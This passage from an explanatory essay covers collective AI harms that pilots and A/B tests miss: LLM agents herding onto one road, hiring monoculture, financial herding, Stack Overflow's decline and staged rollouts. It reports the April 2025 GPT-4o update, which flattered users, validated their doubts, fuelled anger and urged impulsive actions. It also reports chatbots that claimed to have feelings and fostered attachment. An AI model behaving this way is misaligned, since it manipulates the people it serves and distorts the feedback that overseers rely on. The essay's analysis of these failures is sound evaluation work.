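The one-sentence warning told the agents that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. As a result, about 96% of the agents took the other road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road spent 95 minutes travelling and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone. The agents rarely switched, even though they experienced the long trips day after day. When the researchers extended all ten runs to 100 days, the crowding persisted in every run.

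Without a broadcast, the agents coordinated just as badly, but in a different way. Almost all of them switched roads every morning, so the traffic jam moved with them.

The researchers also gave the warning to only some of the agents in groups of 20, while the others received yesterday's travel times:

| Agents given the tip and warning | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 71 minutes |
| 5 of 20 | 65 minutes |
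| 10 of 20 | 69 minutes |
| 15 of 20 | 80 minutes |
| 20 of 20 | 95 minutes |

A pilot at 25% coverage would correctly measure a saving of 6 minutes, but full release would add 24 minutes. Agents who see yesterday's travel times overreact slightly, and about 70% of them take the road that was less crowded. Almost all warned agents avoid that road. When about 30% of the group is warned, the two tendencies roughly cancel and the roads are close to balanced. Beyond that point, each additional warning makes the imbalance worse.

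An A/B test within the pilot would probably also favour the warning. If both kinds of agent kept their average tendencies, 5 warned agents would travel about 3 minutes faster than the 15 others, but 15 warned agents would travel about 31 minutes slower than the other 5. The experiment had only three runs at each level, but groups of 50 agents showed the same pattern, with the shortest trips when 12 were warned.

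### People on the same roads

People did much better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20. Average travel time was 62 minutes both in the groups that saw the previous day's travel times and in those that received the tip and warning. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, so about half took each road. By contrast, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than 10% of the time.

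The comparison is not quite fair to the agents because they, unlike the people, were instructed to consider how other drivers might react. This may have encouraged the agents to try to outguess each other.

In 24 further groups, another 240 people shared the roads with agents. Everyone received the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Agents' average | People's average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
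| 0 | – | 61.8 minutes | 61.8 minutes |
| 5 | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 66.5 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 80.2 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 71.0 minutes |
| 20 | about 96 minutes | – | about 96 minutes |

If people had their agents choose a road for them, an A/B test at 25% coverage would find no difference between users and non-users. The harm would appear later in the rollout and fall on the users. People who chose for themselves learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, the share of these people taking it rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

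This adaptation protected the group as a whole until agents were the majority. It also gives users a reason to stop delegating, if they can see how much faster other people travel. The job applicants in the first section had no such reason, because anyone who stopped using the system would have lost a reply.

Other models did not lock onto one road in the same way. The warning made Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more, but it added only about 3 minutes to the average trip for Haiku and 5 for Gemini. The increases were small partly because trips were already slow with the tip alone, at about 86 minutes for Haiku and 79 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 mini also stopped locking onto one road when the researchers let it reason before answering, and its trips under the warning fell to 70 to 75 minutes.

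However, more reasoning did not always help. With the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting, traffic crowded onto one road even without the warning, and trips took about 92 minutes. A provider therefore could not assume that test results for one model would hold for its successor.

### When the number of agents matters

A small trial can reveal effects that depend on coverage if everyone in a closed group uses the system, as argued in the first section. This works for the road warning, since fully warned groups of 20 and 50 both averaged about 95 minutes. In other settings, the result also depends on group size.

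*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents that had to agree on a word. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. For larger groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities.

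With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups usually settled on "African", and did so more reliably as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance encounters can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and a slight tendency in how agents respond to each other decides it every time. The results of a trial with a few groups of three might therefore look random. Larger groups can also reverse an individual agent's preference. On its own, Meta's Llama model chose "straight" over "gay" more often, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For one pair of words, the outcome for Alibaba's Qwen model still depended partly on chance in groups of up to about 10,000 agents.

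Choosing a word is an artificial task, and every group consisted of copies of one model, any two of which could meet. Even so, Flint and colleagues warn that current tests may miss risks that appear only at particular group sizes. Their simulations offer a partial remedy because they need only one model's response probabilities, so a developer could run them for thousands of agents before releasing any.

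### One screening tool for many employers

In a monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who developed the economic theory of algorithmic monoculture, identified its risk in 2021. When many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, society can be worse off even if the algorithm makes each of them more accurate in isolation (summarised in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026, *The social consequences of AI delegation*).

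In a simple example, two employers each have one job to fill, and only one applicant is outstanding. Each employer's own screening recognises this applicant 70% of the time, and an AI tool does so 85% of the time. The employers choose in random order, and the first to recognise the applicant makes the hire. If both use the tool, they make the same mistakes, but otherwise their mistakes are independent.

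| Screening method | Chance that each employer hires the applicant | Chance that anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 45.5% and 45.5% | 91% |
| One uses the tool | 55% with the tool, 40% without | 95.5% |
| Both use the tool | 42.5% and 42.5% | 85% |

Each employer does better with the tool whatever the other does. If the other uses its own screening, adopting the tool raises an employer's chance from 45.5% to 55%. If the other uses the tool, adopting it raises the chance from 40% to 42.5%. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 45.5% it would have had if neither had adopted it. A pilot with one employer would produce the best outcome, because the tool and the other employer's own judgment would catch each other's mistakes.

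Once the tool recognises the applicant more than 91% of the time, two employers sharing it do better than two relying on their own screening. A monoculture is therefore harmful only when the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the loss of independent judgments.

Applicants also face what researchers call outcome homogenization, in which every employer rejects the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same tool and so make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%.

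| Employers using the same tool | Rejected by all ten, per million qualified applicants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 9 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 |

In every row, each employer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, so an audit of any single employer would find no change. To see the difference, researchers would have to follow applicants across employers. The first row makes hiring without AI look better than it is, because human recruiters also share prejudices and read the same CVs. The relevant comparison is between how often recruiters' mistakes coincide and how often the tools' mistakes do.

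Employers can end up in a monoculture even if they buy different tools. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites Kim et al. (2025) as showing that language models' answers are highly correlated when they are wrong. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if their errors were independent and the wrong answers were equally tempting. Agreement well above that level means one model is a poor check on another. Researchers can measure this agreement without any users by giving many models the same questions.

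### Herding in financial markets

Regulators worry that AI could lead many investors to sell at the same time, but so far they have mostly not observed this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that it found little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes.

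That finding is weak reassurance, because only a few of the 19 jurisdictions that answered the board's member survey collected any data on AI-related market correlations. Direct indicators, such as stress tests or measures of how AI models interact, did not exist. The board suggested rough substitutes, such as counting how many financial institutions use each popular model.

Researchers have observed related effects in financial markets. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper that found an association between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, but it doesn't show that they make the same trades. Ballestero and colleagues cite a more direct study, by Cao et al. (2026), which found field evidence that access to generative AI led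 to a monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) cites evidence that older trading algorithms amplified the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the committee expected AI risks to increase, potentially rapidly, as financial firms planned to use more advanced AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the bank's tests will focus on herding that could make selloffs worse. In June, Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank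 and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which features of trading agents lead to herding.

Today's low use of autonomous trading gives little evidence of what would happen if it became common. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Meng and Chen in which systemic risk grows faster than AI adoption. They tested it with data on the holdings of American investment institutions.

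In the variance formula, the effect of shared advice on the variance grows with the square of coverage, as it does for the similarity of people's writing. The formula therefore predicts a calm market during the early years of adoption, even if herding later becomes severe.

The risk might also persist after people notice it. In most earlier theories, correlated trading becomes less dangerous once traders stop relying on the same signals. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* presents a model in which they can't easily stop, because they have come to depend on AI for their judgments.

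### Ways to restore variety

One reply to these concerns is that people will use competing models whose errors cancel out, but the errors cancel less when the models' advice is correlated. Applying the variance formula to models instead of people gives the size of the difference. Suppose five equally popular models each give their own users correlated advice, with ρ = 0.01. If the models' advice is independent of each other's, the standard deviation of the share of sellers in the market falls from 5 points with a single model to 2.2. If the correlation between the models' advice is 0.6, it falls only to 4.1.

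Ballestero and colleagues measured how much variety competition adds. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some had to give any valid answer, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, and some were rewarded for giving a different one. The researchers then calculated how often two answers matched:

| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
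|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Using different models cut unwanted matches by two thirds, but matches were still more than twice as common as among people. The models' sameness helped when the aim was to match, as when people need to agree on a meeting place. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, compared with 93% for copies of Google's Gemma 3.

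Competition might help less on the two roads, where the models made the same kind of mistake. Ezaki and colleagues did not mix different models in one group, but under the warning only 4% of GPT agents and 13% of Claude and Gemini agents took the recommended road. If a group contained equal numbers of each and none behaved differently, 90% would still take the other road and the average trip would take about 86 minutes.

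Deliberate randomisation works better in principle. If all 50 agents tossed a fair coin each morning, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes, less than with any of the four broadcasts. But language models are poor at choosing randomly on their own. They gave the same answer less often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, or raised the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. Even at extreme temperatures, the models were worse than people at giving different answers. An ordinary random-number generator outside the model would avoid this weakness.

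Randomisation suits choices between equally good options, such as two identical roads. It suits hiring less well, because choosing at random also means choosing worse applicants. The employers in the example need a second judgment that is accurate but makes different mistakes, which is harder to produce than a random choice.

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built teams of AI agents that discussed computer code, job applicants or scientific papers over several rounds. The agents' scores became more alike and more extreme as they talked. In coding, discussion reduced security flaws overall but amplified particular flaws that all the agents overlooked. Rerunning the same team with different random seeds changed the results only superficially. Combining different models did not solve the problem either, because models from different families often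 shared the same blind spots. The agents in these teams influenced each other directly, so the results may not apply to employers who use separate tools and never discuss applicants with one another.

Personalisation may also add variety, but slight differences between users are not enough. The agents on the two roads had different travel histories, and the researchers described some as relaxed about delays and others as impatient, but almost all still reacted to the warning in the same way. Ballestero and colleagues reduced how often the models matched by giving them personas based on the people in their study.

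Giving people different information can work even if they all use the same model, as the partly warned groups show. A navigation company could warn a random 30% of its users each day to keep the roads close to balanced. It would need to know how warned and unwarned users respond, and the right percentage would change with each new model. If several companies served the same roads, each would also need to know what the others were telling their users.

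How much variety a population needs depends on how often people act on AI advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies measure whether people use AI or say they would, not whether they follow its advice in important decisions. If people followed the shared chatbot in 5% of their decisions instead of 10%, ρ would fall from 0.01 to 0.0025 and the swings among a million people would halve. If they followed it in half of their decisions, ρ would be 0.25 and the swings would be five times as large as at 10%.

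## Private benefits that damage shared resources

AI use can wear down a resource that many people rely on, such as a public collection of answers. This damage may take years to appear, whereas drivers who crowd onto one road delay each other the same morning.

Suppose a public archive of advice loses 10% of its value each year as it goes out of date, and new contributions worth 10 units a year keep its value at 100. An AI assistant then answers questions in private, so its users contribute half as much to the archive as before.

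| Coverage | Value after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.95 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 100% | 95 | 80 | 67 | 50 |

A pilot with 1% of people would record the time that users save. It would miss the damage to the archive even if it ran for decades, because so small a group can't deplete it. An A/B test would miss the damage no matter how many people used the AI, because users and non-users consult the same archive and the damage affects both groups.

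### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get a faster answer, but leaves no public answer for the next person with the same problem.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated ChatGPT's early effect by comparing the change in posts on Stack Overflow with the change on four similar forums. Two were programming forums for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom had difficulty getting access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, which ChatGPT could not yet replace because it was poor at advanced mathematics. Relative to these forums, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% at the end of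 that period. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison forums too.

Posting fell more among experienced users than among beginners. Posts fell by about 22% among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before, 15% among those who had posted more often, and 8% among first-time posters. Readers' votes on posts did not change significantly, so the missing posts were probably no worse than the rest.

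In a survey from May 2023, ChatGPT users were 2.7% less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than similar programmers who did not use ChatGPT. This effect is much smaller than the one found by comparing forums, though the two figures measure different things. The survey probably missed many people who had already left the site, and comparing users with non-users would also have missed any decline that both groups shared.

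The forum has since lost nearly all of its new questions. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), people asked 969 questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014.

The decline began before ChatGPT. Annual questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8% a year, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). At that rate, 2025 would have had about 1.05 million questions, but it had 109,000. The site's hostile moderation, which some people blame, is unlikely to be the main cause of the sudden drop, because newcomers were complaining about it years earlier. It may still have made users readier to leave.

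People who don't use AI have probably stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow too. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed in 2025 used AI tools. If the other 21% had kept asking at the old rate, they would have posted about 220,000 questions that year, twice the actual total. This estimate would be too high if the people who asked most were the first to switch to AI.

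People who don't use AI may also have found fewer experts to answer their questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

### Applications that no longer show effort

A good job application takes effort to write, so employers can use it to recognise capable applicants. Economists call this a signal. If AI makes good applications almost effortless to write, the signal weakens for everyone.

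Suppose that half of all applicants are capable. Without AI, 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the others write a letter tailored to the job. With AI, everyone does. Employers can't tell who used AI, but they know how common AI use is and judge letters accordingly. The table shows how likely employers think it is, on average, that an applicant is capable.

| Coverage | Average user | Average non-user | A/B result | Gap between capable and other applicants |
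|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% | – | 36 points |
| 1% | 79.4% | 49.7% | +29.7 points | 35 points |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | +20 points | 12 points |
| 100% | 50% | – | – | 0 points |

The average over all applicants is 50% in every row because AI has not made anyone more capable, so users gain only at the expense of non-users. The last column shows how well employers can tell applicants apart, which hardly changes in a pilot.

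*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for short jobs, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An AI model scored applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the specific job. The researchers measured effort as the time between opening a job post and applying.

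Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent more time wrote higher-scoring applications and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. An application that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when the average asking price was $149. By mid-2024, the same difference in score helped only as much as a $15 cut, and scores no longer predicted good work. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

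Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by building a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the most capable fifth 19% less often and those in the least capable fifth 14% more often. More capable workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not easily win jobs by charging less. Workers' reputations and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Wages fell by 5%, which made up for employers' losses from hiring less capable workers. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%.

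The simulation is an extreme case, since real applications kept some of their influence and employers could look for other signals. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website's introduction of its AI tool in April 2023 for members on certain paid plans. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although this estimate was not robust. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool.

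Employers adapted by paying more attention to work history. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, and the researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the first five months. This suggests that work history made up for at least some of the loss. But relying on it may favour established workers over capable newcomers.

Employers' attention is another shared resource. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release, while the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. An application's chance of success fell by 55%. The increase in applications resembles the first section's example, though some of it may come from more people looking for freelance work.

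### When general knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI could erode a society's knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and learns something that could help others.

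She makes the effort for the sake of her own system and ignores the benefit to others. Everyone does the same, so everyone free-rides on what others have learned, and people learn too little even without AI. AI then gives people advice about their particular case, so they have less reason to learn and add less to general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge changes according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·I·e(t)) + Σ²

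where X is how precise general knowledge is, e is each person's effort, and I is the number of people who pool what they learn. λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. People make more effort when X is high, because general knowledge makes it more useful to study their own case. They make less effort when AI advice is more accurate.

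Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. When X is small, the amount of knowledge that becomes obsolete in each period is proportional to X². The payoff to effort is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). The critical value of ε is 4, where the two exponents are equal.

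Suppose X is already very small and then halves. The amount that becomes obsolete falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, effort only halves, leaving enough for knowledge to recover. If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

When ε is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not make it collapse. When ε is above 4, general knowledge can survive only if AI's accuracy stays below a threshold and the stock of knowledge starts above a tipping point. Otherwise it disappears. Under fairly general conditions, improving AI's accuracy beyond a certain level makes people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest capping accuracy, after a temporary moratorium if knowledge has already fallen too far.

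In the model, AI advice always benefits a person if X is held fixed, so a pilot would give a favourable result even in a society heading for collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort with respect to its payoff. A value of 4 is high, because a 10% fall in the payoff would then reduce effort by about a third. Curiosity, professional norms and compulsory training could keep the value lower. Stack Overflow's decline doesn't show how high the elasticity is, because people who stopped asking questions in public may still be learning from chatbots.

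The model also assumes that knowledge of a particular case is useless without general knowledge. This assumption fits a doctor who must interpret AI advice better than it fits a programmer whose AI agent fixes the bug by itself. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people in it can't pass on what they know.

AI could also add to general knowledge. In an extension of the model where AI adds knowledge at a steady rate, general knowledge never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where computers can check the results, as in games, algorithms and formal proofs. AI could also help people pool what they learn, and if it did this well enough, general knowledge might not decline at all.

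### Harm or ordinary substitution

Losing a resource is ordinary substitution if something else serves its users at least as well. Much of Stack Overflow's decline fits this description. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to classify 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions made up about 33% before ChatGPT and 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics that already had many questions. Repeating such a question adds little to public knowledge, and a chatbot can usually answer it at once.

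Advanced questions became a larger share of a much smaller total. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025. Losing advanced questions is more worrying, because the answers may not exist anywhere else. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% in the months after ChatGPT's launch, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%. That increase can't have lasted, because the total fell to fewer than 1,000 questions a month.

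The knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) argues that only the way people access knowledge has changed. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that programmers may now work through problems in private chats and company wikis. *Coding Alone?* found a related change on GitHub, where programmers share code, with a weaker link between how much people produced and how much they took part in public exchanges.

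Even if chatbots answer every question, a move from public forums to private chats leaves less information for everyone else. Anyone could read Stack Overflow, but only an AI company can learn from its users' chats. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives established companies an advantage over new competitors. They also feared that a shortage of public posts would hold back future models. So far the shortage has not stopped AI from getting much better at programming, perhaps because developers can also train models on code that a computer has tested.

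The job application letter itself is a small loss. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant on Freelancer.com spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter. The harm falls on capable people who have no other way to show their ability, and it would shrink if employers found another way to recognise them. Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring more people for short trials, so that employers can judge their work directly.

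A useful test in programming would compare AI answers about software released since programmers left the forum with answers about older software. If the newer answers are just as good, other sources have replaced what the forum provided. If they are worse, and programmers can't find the solutions in public sources either, AI use has helped individual programmers while reducing the public knowledge they all rely on.

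## Staged rollouts and A/B tests

Staged rollouts and A/B tests are the usual checks between a pilot and full release. Which harms they catch depends on what the provider measures and how long it waits before the next step.

### How a staged rollout works

A typical staged rollout has five steps. The table gives example sizes for a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, the number ChatGPT had in April 2025 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

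| Step | Who gets the new version | What the provider watches | What can halt the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1,000 employees | Test scores, obvious failures, testers' impressions | A failed safety test |
| Opt-in testing | 10,000 volunteers | Written feedback | Many complaints about the same behaviour |
| Small random share | 5 million users (1%) | Ratings, usage and errors, compared with the old version | A clear drop in a measure chosen in advance |
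| Wider steps | 50 million, then 250 million | The same measures, rarer failures, load on the servers | A serious failure, even a rare one |
| Full release | All 500 million | Complaints, press reports, changes over time | A harm that justifies withdrawing the version |

Each step can reveal rarer harms. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,000 employees has a problem, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 330. If none of 5 million users has one, the highest likely risk falls to about 1 in 1.7 million, provided someone would notice a single case. Volunteers may give more detailed feedback than other users, but they are probably keener on new technology, so a fair comparison needs a random share of users.

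False alarms make it hard to decide when to halt a release. A provider that compares 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even when the two versions are equally good. It helps to choose a few measures in advance and decide how large a drop would stop the release, but a harm outside those measures will not stop it.

A provider can usually switch users back to the old version quickly, but it can't take back advice that people have already followed or messages they have sent with the new version's help. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

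### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, passed the company's checks but made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

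The offline tests, which run a model on fixed prompts without users, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but its release checks included no test for it. The company decided to release the new version based on the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

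The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

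The rollout therefore finished two days before the company recognised the problem. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it instead of potentially hundreds of millions. The company still might not have noticed the problem, because although five million users can produce plenty of complaints, their ratings would probably have been as good as those in the A/B test.

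### Why the A/B test missed the flattery

The A/B test missed the flattery because it lacked the right measure. A small trial with that measure could have shown it, since the flattery was present in single conversations. If the old version sided with the user in 50% of conversations about personal disputes and the new one did so in 60%, the difference (d = 0.2) would take only 400 conversations per version to detect. A developer could even run this test without users, by sending the same prompts to both versions and counting the flattering replies.

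The measures OpenAI did use also overlapped too much with what the model had been trained to improve. Its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a good result partly confirmed that this training had worked.

In a 2025 commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers. But the testers' warning was vague, and a company that halted a launch whenever someone felt something was slightly off might release very little. Their unease would have been most useful as a reason to look for a specific fault, for example by comparing how the two versions replied to people describing a quarrel.

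OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the A/B test looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some releases would have an extra phase with opt-in testers.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

By 2026, OpenAI was also having unreleased models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, the method described in the section on rare harms. OpenAI can then measure how often a model's replies are flattering before releasing it.

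In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction for longer may not be enough. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants consistently found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. Satisfaction scores over those three weeks would have been higher for the version that left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

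Even a good measure of flattery would have missed some social consequences. Counting flattering replies does not show whether quarrels last longer when both sides consult a chatbot, whether friends lose the chance to correct each other, or whether later models will flatter more because they learn from today's ratings. A developer can stop a flattering update without measuring these effects, but would need to know about them to decide how much flattery is acceptable. Comparing the update with the previous version can't settle that question if the previous version flattered people too.

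### Novelty, habit and learning

A short A/B test can be misleading even when it measures the right thing, because people's reactions change with experience. They may try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which researchers call a novelty effect. They may keep using a feature out of habit when they no longer enjoy it much. They also learn which features deserve their attention.

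In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how such reactions develop over four weeks. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers made some versions of the chatbot warm and others cold by altering the internal activity of a Llama model. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user.

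In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. A test on the first day would have shown nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month. Helpfulness ratings showed no such pattern, so the novelty affected how the conversations felt rather than how useful they were.

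Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because about 25% would have fallen into this group if each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down at random.

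The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern of attachment. The warm versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. A company that tracked only how often people came back could mistake this attachment for satisfaction.

### How a holdout reveals a delayed loss

A holdout is a group of users whom a provider keeps on the old version for months to measure slow effects. Some of the best-developed methods come from advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how Google search users learn to ignore ads, or to pay more attention to them, depending on the ads they have seen.

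As an invented example, suppose that showing more ads raises clicks by 6% at once, but that users gradually become up to 10% less willing to click. After t days, their willingness has fallen by

10% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

Hohnhold and colleagues found that exponential curves of this kind described the learning in their experiments reasonably well.

| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Clicks compared with the holdout |
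|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.1% | +4.8% |
| 1 month | 3.9% | +1.8% |
| 3 months | 7.8% | −2.2% |
| Long run | 10% | −4.6% |

After a one-week test, a company would adopt the extra ads and eventually lose clicks.

In practice, a falling line of results like this one is hard to interpret. The immediate effect of extra ads also varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and these swings can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for them with statistical models, so they changed the experiment in two ways:

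1. **A period of equal treatment at the end.** After about three months, both groups see the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what users learned earlier. In the example, people who had seen more ads would at first click 7.8% less.
2. **A new comparison group every day.** Each day, a random group of users who normally see the old ads gets the extra ads for that day only. It sees the same ads as the long-term group but has not had time to learn from them. The difference between the two would be 3.9% after a month, so researchers can follow the loss as it grows.

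The effects of learning were strong on smartphones. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, which improved both users' experience and its business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also describes a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, mainly the quality of the ads people saw. Building the model was slow because each three-month study supplied only one data point. A chatbot developer would face the same problem in predicting, say, users' loneliness after a year from their conversations in the first week.

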